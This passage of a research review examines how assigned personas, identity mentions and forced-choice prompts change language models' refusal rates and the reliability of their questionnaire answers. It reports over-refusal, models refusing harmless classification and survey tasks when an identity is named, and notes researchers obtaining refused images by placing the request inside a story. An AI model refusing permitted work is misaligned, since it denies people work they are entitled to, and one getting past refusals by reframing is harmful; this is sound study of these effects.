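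Gupta and colleagues counted abstentions as errors. Abstentions made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious persona and 35% for the atheist persona, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. These are shares of the errors, so abstentions were a smaller share of all answers. A persona described only as "a human" scored no differently from no persona at all, which suggests that the social identity lowered the scores, rather than role-play itself.

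The researchers also tried telling GPT-3.5 not to refuse, which is a very mild permission-granting preamble. This barely reduced the accuracy gap between personas. They measured accuracy, not refusals, so the model may have replaced some abstentions with wrong answers. Giving the persona relevant expertise worked much better, for example by making the disabled person a historian when the questions were about history. This result fits the idea that the model was acting out what it took to be the persona's abilities. However, adding expertise only helps a researcher who knows the subject of the questions in advance.

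### Near-synonyms with different refusal rates

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) told seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, to adopt each of 162 personas, and gave them exam questions, attitude questionnaires and tweets to rate for offensiveness. They also tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" to show how much a model's behaviour varies with wording alone. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a refusing phrase and their program could not extract an answer from it.

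Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused five times as often for "black person" as for "african american person", and three times as often for "homosexual person" as for "gay person". The terms in each pair are close but not exact synonyms, so the models were probably reacting to particular words rather than following a deliberate policy about social groups.

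GPT-4 was just as inconsistent about politicians. It refused 22.82% of the questionnaire items as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% as Jörg Haider, an Austrian far-right leader. It usually explained its refusals by saying that it could not respond as a real person, a reason that applies equally to both.

"Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models. Its refusal rate averaged 9.02%, followed by "white person" at 4.31%. "Straight person" was the least refused sexuality in six models. Luz de Araujo and Roth consider these differences potentially unfair but accept that developers may want high refusal rates for personas such as Adolf Hitler (12.09%) or a person with a fascist ideology (10.53%).

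A prompt that assigns an identity also mentions it, so a persona study has to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the word. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that merely mentioning a demographic group can make a model refuse a harmless prompt. In one example, Llama 3 8B declined to reply because its response might seem discriminatory. Refusal rates also vary with the group that a request targets. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among requests that target religious groups, GPT-4o, Llama 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists.

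### An experiment with four factors

Suppose a researcher gives Llama 2 a Muslim persona, shows it offensive comments and finds that it refuses to rate 80% of them. The cause could be the persona, the comments, the wording of the instruction or a general tendency of Llama 2 to refuse. A factorial experiment varies all four, combining every persona with every task, wording and model. The researcher can then average over three factors to see the effect of the fourth, and check whether an effect exists only in certain combinations.

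Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, used this design to study false refusals. Their 15 identities were:

- a man, a woman, a transgender man, a transgender woman and a non-binary person
- a Black, a White and an Asian person
- a Jewish, a Christian, a Muslim, an atheist and a religious person
- a physically disabled and an able-bodied person

The researchers tested 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on three tasks: logical inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive a text is. They expected identity to be irrelevant to logical inference and the offensiveness task to produce the most refusals.

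The nine wordings combined three phrasings with three response formats: open, which did not restrict the reply; label-only, which instructed the model to give only the label; and forced choice.

With 15 identities and nine wordings, each text has 135 possible prompts. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew ten of these combinations at random for each text. They used about 1,000 texts for each possible label, which produced 30,000 prompts for logical inference, 50,000 for politeness and 47,010 for offensiveness. Each of the 16 models received every prompt, for a total of about two million replies. Random sampling works here because every identity was paired with a similar mix of texts and wordings. Each identity appeared in roughly 3,100 offensiveness prompts per model, enough to measure a refusal rate of 20% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

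The table gives the percentage of false refusals, averaged over the identities. All of these models have since been superseded.

| Model | Logical inference | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.87 | 30.08 | 76.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56 | 35.69 | 87.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
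| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.15 | 11.86 | 17.27 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 2.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.07 | 0.72 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 7.71 | 13.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 2.02 | 3.80 |
| Mean | 1.37 | 5.64 | 14.68 |

The means are misleading because the two Llama 2 models raise them so much. Without those two, the mean refusal rate falls to 0.03% for logical inference, 1.7% for politeness and 5.1% for offensiveness. Half of the 16 models refused at most about 2% of the offensiveness prompts.

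Refusals fell steeply from one Llama generation to the next. Among models of similar size, the refusal rate on offensiveness prompts went from 76.54% in Llama 2 7B to 23.45% in Llama 3 8B and 6.12% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B almost never refused. Qwen's rate also fell, from 17.27% in Qwen 1.5 32B to zero in Qwen 2.5 32B. The first generation of Gemma hardly ever refused, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness prompts and 7.71% of the politeness prompts. Size doesn't explain the increase, since both the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 refused less than the 9B version.

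### How much the identities added

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran the offensiveness task without naming an identity, to isolate the effect of naming one. For five models, they report how much naming an identity increased the refusal rate. Subtracting this increase from the rate with an identity gives the rate without one. The table gives the increase in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

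| Model | No identity | With identity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 74.98 | 87.36 | 12.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.37 | 23.45 | 14.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.00 | 17.27 | 17.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03 | 13.18 | 13.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.02 | 3.80 | 3.78 |

Llama 2 13B refused three quarters of the prompts that named no identity, so most of its refusals had another cause, probably the offensive texts themselves. Qwen 1.5 32B and the two Gemma 2 models almost never refused unless a prompt named an identity. The researchers list six other models as having no refusals in either condition, although the main table shows refusal rates of up to 0.39% for some of them.

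Averaged over models and tasks, the identities with the highest refusal rates were a Black person (14.67%), a White person (12.34%), a transgender woman (8.43%), a Muslim (8.33%) and a transgender man (8.28%). Those with the lowest were a Christian (5.62%), a woman (4.53%), an atheist (4.49%), a man (4.32%) and an able-bodied person (4.24%).

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that refusals are especially likely for vulnerable groups. But White people had the second-highest refusal rate, which doesn't fit that description well. It seems more likely that any mention of Black or White people made some models refuse more often, which would also fit the word-triggered refusals that Luz de Araujo and Roth found. The pattern also varied by model. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 together refused 47.85% of the time for a Black person and 41.49% for a White person, whereas Qwen 1.5 32B refused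 most for non-binary people (16.33%) and transgender men (15.29%).

### Ranking the causes

The researchers ranked the four factors by how far each one shifts the refusal rate. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, their measure is based on this quantity:

*importance of a factor* = average of | refusal rate for one value of the factor − overall refusal rate |

The model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the identity and the wording. Overall, the models refused about 8% of the prompts. Based on a rough calculation from the published rates, knowing which model received a prompt shifts the expected refusal rate by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for the task and 2 for the identity.

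A logistic regression estimated how much each factor multiplies the odds of refusal (the number of refusals per answer) when the others stay the same. Switching from logical inference to offensiveness multiplied the odds by about 64. Switching the assigned identity from an atheist to a Black person multiplied them by about 14. Compared with one of the open wordings, the six stricter ones cut the odds by 77% to 86%, so even wording, the lowest-ranked factor, had a considerable effect.

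Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues state that identities increase refusals in most cases, but also that the effect of personas has been overestimated. Both can be true because adding an identity can raise a susceptible model's refusal rate by more than ten percentage points, yet this increase is small compared with the differences among the 16 models tested. Llama 2 refused most offensiveness prompts, while Qwen 2.5 refused almost none. Someone who tested only Llama 2 or Qwen 1.5 32B could easily mistake a fault of that model for a general effect of personas.

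However, the ranking depends on which models the researchers included. Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 are so different that the choice of model was almost bound to rank first. If the study had included only Qwen 1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, the identity would have ranked much higher, because neither model refused without one. The study also didn't rerun the earlier experiments or test GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show that the earlier measurements were wrong, only that the results don't generalise to all models.

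Averages over all models also hide the effect of the wording. With the open format, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 51.98% of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65%. Their overall rates imply that both refused only about 0.2% of the time with the two stricter formats, so a short instruction to answer only with the label eliminated nearly all their refusals. Llama 2 seems to have refused more with the stricter formats. The 13B model refused 74.29% of the open prompts but 87.36% overall, so it must have refused about 94% of the stricter ones, if both figures cover the same prompts. The researchers say that models tend to refuse more when nothing forces them to answer, but the two models that refused most are exceptions.

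### Did the experiment measure refusals to play a role?

This experiment is better evidence about speaking for a group than about adopting an identity. Its prompts asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive or not offensive, without assigning the model an identity. Gupta and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and Roth instead told the model "You are" followed by the identity. A model told to be a Muslim may respond that it is an AI and has no religion, while a model asked to predict what a Muslim would say may reasonably respond that Muslims differ.

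Naming an identity also changed the grammar of the prompt. Prompts without an identity were commands to classify or label a text, while most prompts with one were questions about what somebody would do. The increases of up to 17 points therefore combine the effects of naming an identity and of asking about a third person. Asking how "a person" would classify the text could have separated the two. Comparisons between identities aren't affected, because all 15 appeared in the same sentences.

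The scoring makes the comparison even less certain. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with any phrase on a list. The list includes "no" followed by a comma or a full stop, so if a prompt asks whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive, the answer "No, they would probably see it as a joke" counts as a refusal. The list also includes "it's impossible" and "it is not accurate", which could begin a sensible objection to guessing the opinion of a whole group.

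Such replies are much more likely when the prompt asks a question about a group than when it tells the model to label a text, so they would inflate the difference that the researchers attribute to personas. They are also most likely in the open format, where nearly all the refusals of Qwen 1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B occurred. Those refusals may have been miscounted answers, but an open format also gives a model room for a genuine refusal. Counting the replies that began with "no" would largely settle the question.

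The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked the classifications by hand, but they expect the true refusal rates to be slightly higher than reported because a list of phrases misses some refusals. For the open questions, the reported rates could just as well be too high. Large differences between models are more reliable, because a scoring error is unlikely to explain why Llama 2 13B refused 75% of prompts that named no identity and were not questions.

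### Evidence from later models

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) came closest to a replication in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*. They asked models how a person with up to five given characteristics would rate politeness and offensiveness texts from the same collection. The models were small and no longer current. On offensiveness, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.08% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 7B 1.69% and Llama 3.2 3B 3.29%. The published rate for Gemma 3 12B is 0.83%, but the refusal count implies about 1.4% if Gemma received as many prompts as the others. Both figures are far below Gemma 2 9B's 13.18%, so the rise in Gemma's refusals may not have continued.

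The result for Llama 3.2 3B is surprising, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had found almost no refusals in that model. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) also found a noticeable refusal rate when the same model predicted the values of social groups. Some of those refusals may have been formatting errors, because the study counted any reply without a valid number as a refusal, and further training on the task eliminated them. Still, a refusal rate near zero in one experiment doesn't guarantee the same rate with other prompts. Kamruzzaman and colleagues don't report separate refusal rates for prompts with and without an identity, so their figures can't show how many refusals the identities caused.

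*Behavioral Coherence* directly assigned identities to models and gave them an abortion survey. The larger models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, completed it for all 627 personas. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three runs for 107 personas, but all three times for only 17 of them. For most of the affected personas, then, refusal depended partly on chance, and the identity only changed how likely it was. The model refused more often for teenagers, very religious women and women who had not finished high school.

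The best evidence on models from late 2026 concerns the user's identity. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) placed a short biography, beginning with a line such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", before questions from national election surveys. They varied ideology, race, gender, age and education in a factorial design with 2,700 biographies. The table shows the percentage of first attempts refused, for the five models that refused at least 1% of the time.

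| Model | Overall | Most refused topic | Widest gap between identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | Gaza (59) | Indigenous 43, mixed race 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9 | Abortion (72) | Conservative 26, neutral 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8 | Abortion (23) | Conservative 13, liberal 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4 | Abortion (30) | Less than 5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4 | Abortion (17) | Less than 5 points |

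The model and the topic affected refusals more than the user's identity did. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine, a far larger difference than the 14-point gap between conservative and neutral users. The effect of race differed between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout refused white users most often, but Llama 3.1 8B refused them less often than almost any other racial group.

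Adding a biography of the user apparently made Claude Haiku 5.5 slightly less likely to answer. It gave usable answers to 92% of the survey questions without a biography and 88% with one, even though the researchers resubmitted failed biography prompts up to five times. GPT-6 Luna reached 100% in both conditions. The biographies described the user, however, and the models weren't asked to adopt those identities. A model might decline to give a political opinion to a self-described conservative but still give one when told to play a conservative.

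On average, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.615 points on a five-point scale. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues filled in the missing answers with the most extreme values, the difference could be anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146, so the missing answers could even reverse its direction. For GPT-6 Luna, which left almost nothing unanswered after the retries, the same calculation gives a range of only 0.676 to 0.682.

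## Whether the extra answers are reliable

A preamble can get a model to answer every question without making the answers useful. Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the consistency and precision of test scores, and validity as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A chat model's answers are reliable if they stay the same when a researcher repeats or rewords the questions. They have ecological validity, the kind that matters most in practice, if they match what the model does in ordinary use. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

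A valid response rate doesn't measure whether a model's answers are consistent or whether they reflect the trait being tested. A model that picks options at random can answer all 100 items of a questionnaire, but on a five-point scale it will repeat its answer only about a fifth of the time when asked again. A model that always picks "agree" also answers all 100 items and repeats itself perfectly, but its score reflects only that habit. If a preamble raises the response rate from 70% to 90%, the extra answers could be random picks or automatic agreement. The light role in AIPsychoBench changed average scores by only 2% to 3%, but that figure excludes the extra answers because it covers only questions that the models also answered without the role.

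### The dispute over ChatGPT's politics

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used roles to look for a political bias that ChatGPT denied having. Their questionnaire was the Political Compass, a set of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It has four options, scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", and no neutral one. They collected answers from the model without a role, which they called its default, and then in the roles of an average Democrat, an average Republican and a radical member of each party. They repeated the questionnaire 100 times, shuffled the propositions each time and averaged the answers. Then they fitted this equation across the 62 propositions:

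*default answer* = β₀ + β₁ × *answer in the role* + error

In standardised form, β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. It is 1 if the default answers rise and fall exactly with the role's, 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and −1 if the default answers fall exactly as the role's rise. The correlation was 0.96 for the average Democrat, −0.12 for the average Republican, 0.94 for the radical Democrat and −0.86 for the radical Republican. It was 0.97 for a supporter of Lula in Brazil and 0.98 for a Labour supporter in the UK. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic left-wing bias.

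Motoki and colleagues also ran two checks. On 62 politically neutral questions written by ChatGPT itself, the default answers correlated strongly with those it gave in both party roles, as they should if the main result was about politics. The other check asked the model to play members of different professions. Its answers as a member of the military were closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's, although American service members lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of bias. It could also mean that the model played its roles inaccurately, which would weaken the main result because that result assumes the party roles are realistic.

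Individual answers varied a great deal. On the proposition with the widest spread, the default answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.905. With 100 answers, the standard error of that mean is about 0.09. But averaging reduces only random variation, and an error caused by the wording of the prompt would affect all 100 answers.

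Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, found such an error and several others. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published on AI Snake Oil, they pointed out that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that ChatGPT did not use. They then asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 refused 33 and answered 24 directly, while GPT-4 refused 52 and answered five directly. In the remaining cases, the models disclaimed any personal opinion but then offered a viewpoint.

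But when Narayanan and Kapoor told the models to pick a multiple-choice option, both answered directly about 80% of the time. In the original study, text-davinci-003 had never refused under the more restrictive prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI trained its models to follow formatting instructions closely because such instructions usually come from programs that would break if the model replied with a disclaimer. If so, a high response rate under forced choice mainly shows that a model follows formatting instructions.

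The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, whose findings Narayanan and Kapoor report. The original prompt asked for the proposition, the model's own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice on one line. When Fraser listed the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" choices agreed with the Republican's most of the time. The correlation of 0.96 may therefore be due in large part to the order of the parties in the prompt. Shuffling the propositions 100 times could not reveal this, because the parties stayed in the same order each time. Fraser also found strong evidence that the model, given all the propositions in one prompt, eventually stopped doing the task and answered them all the same way.

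None of this shows that ChatGPT was neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may express liberal views to users. They consider GPT-3.5's 24 direct answers far too many for a chatbot that is supposed to keep out of politics. Their count also depends on their decision to score replies that gave only the view of a third party, such as economists, as refusals.

The original authors came closest to answering these objections in a later paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025). They had GPT-4 answer a Pew Research Center quiz 200 times as an average American, and compared the results on 19 questions with those of Pew's survey respondents. This meant the model was no longer judged only against its own impressions of each party. The regression coefficient linking GPT-4's average American to real left-wing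 Americans was 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the real average American. The difference suggests a left-wing lean, but with so few questions it is less than twice its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent.

The new prompt told GPT-4 that its answers would not count as its own opinions. This makes disclaimers less necessary, but it also changes what the study measures. Misrepresenting the average American's views is a fault in a model, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a political leaning of its own.

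The second paper also addresses the objection that people don't use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write paragraphs on political themes from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. On most themes the average text was closer to the left-wing one, but on some, such as American military supremacy, it was closer to the right-wing one. GPT-4 also refused to produce images of some themes from a right-wing perspective, but never refused a left-wing one. The researchers got the missing images by placing the request inside a story, and saw nothing apparently offensive in them. The refusals were themselves evidence of bias, and a study that reported only the completed set of images would have left out that evidence.

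### What forced choice does to the answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested the questionnaire method more thoroughly. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, and ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. They gave the test's 62 propositions, at temperature zero, to ten models, all long superseded: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

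Without forced choice, the prompt listed the four options but didn't tell the model to pick one. The two Mistral models gave valid answers to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions, Llama 2 13B to 45.2% and Llama 2 7B to 6.5%. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the other GPT model gave one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it argued for both sides. Only 6% were refusals to provide any answer. Most of the replies that forced choice is meant to fix therefore discussed the proposition without taking a side.

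The researchers next tried four instructions of increasing force. The mildest told the model to reply only with an option's label, and the strongest said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother if the model did not choose. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and one Mistral model always did. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers with any of the four instructions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor got direct answers from it about 80% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and probably different versions of the model, so neither figure describes how GPT-4 responds to forced choice in general.

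Röttger and colleagues tested reliability by rewording the opening question in ten ways for the two models that answered most often, the newer GPT-3.5 and the older Mistral. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. The models' exact positions on the compass were also unreliable. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the positions that the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The general direction was reliable, since both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording.

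In the last experiment, the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post about a proposition. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither changed in the other direction on any proposition. Most changes on economic questions were towards the right, and most on social questions were towards the libertarian side.

A one-way pattern like this suggests that the model tends either to agree with whatever a multiple-choice question states or to disagree in essays. Röttger and colleagues mention an earlier result that supports the first explanation. GPT-3.5 appeared much more centrist when another team gave it negated versions of the propositions. A model that really held left-wing views would have rejected the negated statements as firmly as it had accepted the originals. The essay prompts also told the model to take a clear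 stance, so the essays aren't a neutral standard either.

Forced choice may also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that they had an equal preference or that the answer depended on circumstances. When stating their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral options between 48.2% and 100% of the time. If forced to choose, the same models would have produced a full set of preferences, many of them close to arbitrary. Some models may pick a neutral option merely because it is available, so these rates don't measure indifference exactly, but they show that forced choice can make a model look far more decided than it would if it could answer neutrally.

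### Does a role reveal an answer or create one?

Some researchers believe that post-training teaches a model to say it has no opinions without removing the tendencies it learned from its training text, and that giving it a role or a forced choice reveals those tendencies. One team that Röttger and colleagues quote described its prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". This view is somewhat plausible, because a model that declines to state a view on taxation must still choose which arguments to put first when a user asks for an essay on it.

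The opposing position is that the answer comes from the role. A model told to answer as a person taking a test predicts what that person would say, and its answer would change if it were given a different person to play. Röttger and colleagues lean towards this position on forced choice, which they think substantively changes how a model responds instead of revealing its values. But the models gave the same opinion on some propositions however they were prompted, so Röttger and colleagues place them somewhere between a single stable character and a collection of possible ones.

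If a role reveals a disposition the model already has, different roles with little detail should all produce the same answer. That answer should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and it should predict what the model does on ordinary tasks without a role. If the role instead creates the answer, the answer should follow the character's description and have little to do with how the model behaves without the role. A disclaimer doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a model trained to disclaim opinions would do so in either case.

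Another test is possible when a model refuses an item on some attempts and answers it on others. Suppose it answers in 30 of 100 attempts without a role and in 95 of 100 with one. If 27 of the 30 answers without a role are "agree" and the first position is correct, about 90% of the answers under the role should also be "agree". A much lower share would suggest that the role changed the answer. A similar share would be weaker evidence for the first position, because the 30 attempts that produced answers may not be typical of the other 70.

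### Consistent answers that depend on the character

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured separately how much answers vary when a researcher repeats a question and how much they vary when the persona changes. They gave 15 models 100 personas and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 0 to 5. The models, since superseded, came from the Claude 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 series. Each model answered each item ten times as each persona, which makes 30,000 requests per model. The two measures are:

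*robustness* = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of repeated answers by the same persona

*susceptibility* = average standard deviation between the mean answers of different personas

Robustness differed between models by a factor of about 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its repeated answers had an average standard deviation of 0.009 points. DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok 4 models scored about 3.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30 points. A standard deviation of about 0.3 results when one answer in ten differs from the other nine by one point. The least robust models were about that inconsistent on a typical item. A model would get Claude Sonnet 4.5's score if one answer in ten differed by a point on about 3% of items and all ten matched on the rest.

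Susceptibility differed little between models, ranging from about 0.66 to 1.04 points (a factor of 1.6), and was unrelated to robustness (correlation −0.03). Even for the least consistent models, changing the persona moved the answers at least twice as much as repeating the question did. A researcher who asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same question ten times in one role will almost always get the same answer, but that answer depends on the role at least as much as on the model.

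Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training because model family explains about 96% of its variation, and they suggest that susceptibility comes from pretraining. The inference about post-training is reasonable but indirect, since families also differ in their training data and architecture. The robustness scores apply only at the temperature they used, 0.1, and would fall at higher settings. Susceptibility is not a fault in itself, because a model that plays 100 different people should give different answers. The personas described specific characters, so the experiment supports the second position for roles of that kind but provides much less evidence about a light role.

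When a model imitates real people, researchers can compare its answers with those people's own. In 2023, political scientists told ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The prompts gave each respondent's age, race, income, education, party and other traits. ChatGPT answered 30 times as each respondent, rating feelings towards 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

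For every group the researchers compared, ChatGPT's average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a generous standard on a question where people disagree widely. ChatGPT's individual ratings varied too little. Its data implied that a study of whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012 would need only 33 partisan respondents, whereas the human data called for almost ten times as many. ChatGPT did worse still at reproducing the relationships between respondents' traits and their ratings. In regressions of ratings on traits, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, so about one coefficient in seven would have led a researcher to the reverse of the human finding.

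The ratings also changed over time when the team ran one simple prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to those from April, but by July the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. OpenAI had updated the model on 25 June without changing its name. Repeating a prompt many times in one week can't reveal this kind of unreliability.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

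Jung and colleagues tested both reliability and validity on questions that a model can reasonably decline to answer. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and tried to reduce the number that refused by strictly instructing them to pick an option. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and several sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, none of them current.

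When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans who answered both versions. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the options was much more disruptive. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, about what random choice among five or six options would produce, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale. These models returned usable answers, but the answers depended more on an option's position in the list than on its content.

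To test the questionnaires' validity, Jung and colleagues paired each one with a realistic task. The models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The researchers then ranked the models by test score and by behaviour. The two rankings correlated weakly or negatively, and on sexism and racism the models with the lowest test scores tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women used many words about warmth and generosity, which can harm a candidate for a leadership job. Within model families, larger models often scored as less racist but gave housing advice that differed more by race.

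Models that scored higher on the sexism questionnaire also scored higher on the racism one (correlation 0.47), as people do, but a model could produce this pattern simply by having learned which survey answers go together. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, a forced answer to a sensitive item can be as much a product of safety training as the disclaimer it replaced. Their evidence is limited because they used only one task for each scale, and counting stereotyped words in letters is a narrow measure of sexism.

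The items in the study by Contreras concern the habits of chat models, which rules out another possible explanation, that human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. The 25 models refused almost none of the items, and their answers were highly reliable. Scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or more, and items meant to measure the same trait agreed closely. If a high response rate and good reliability were enough, these scores should have predicted behaviour.

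To check, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits. Three of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
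| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Human and AI raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly unrelated to the human ratings. Guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, is the most informative case because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but even there self-reports barely predicted reply length in words (correlation 0.12).

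With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for the mean correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a strong average relationship. Contreras also suggests that a questionnaire may itself bring out a survey-taking character. If it does, the answers may not come from the character that ordinary users meet, even after the role is removed from the prompt.

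In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model a role changes its behaviour as well as its answers. They used 12 now-outdated chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models. The behavioural tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of sycophancy, in which the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees a user disagree. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness they reported (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user (0.03, *p* = 0.67). Without such personas, only about 24% of the links between reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

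*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) similarly found that prompts describing a disposition towards risk had little effect on behaviour.

Self-reports can predict behaviour under narrower conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in the coming game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across tasks on risk, sycophancy and honesty, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, within the usual range for people. For broad personality traits, the correlation was at most 0.07 on the same tasks. The correlation for intentions also varied by model, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had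 reported.

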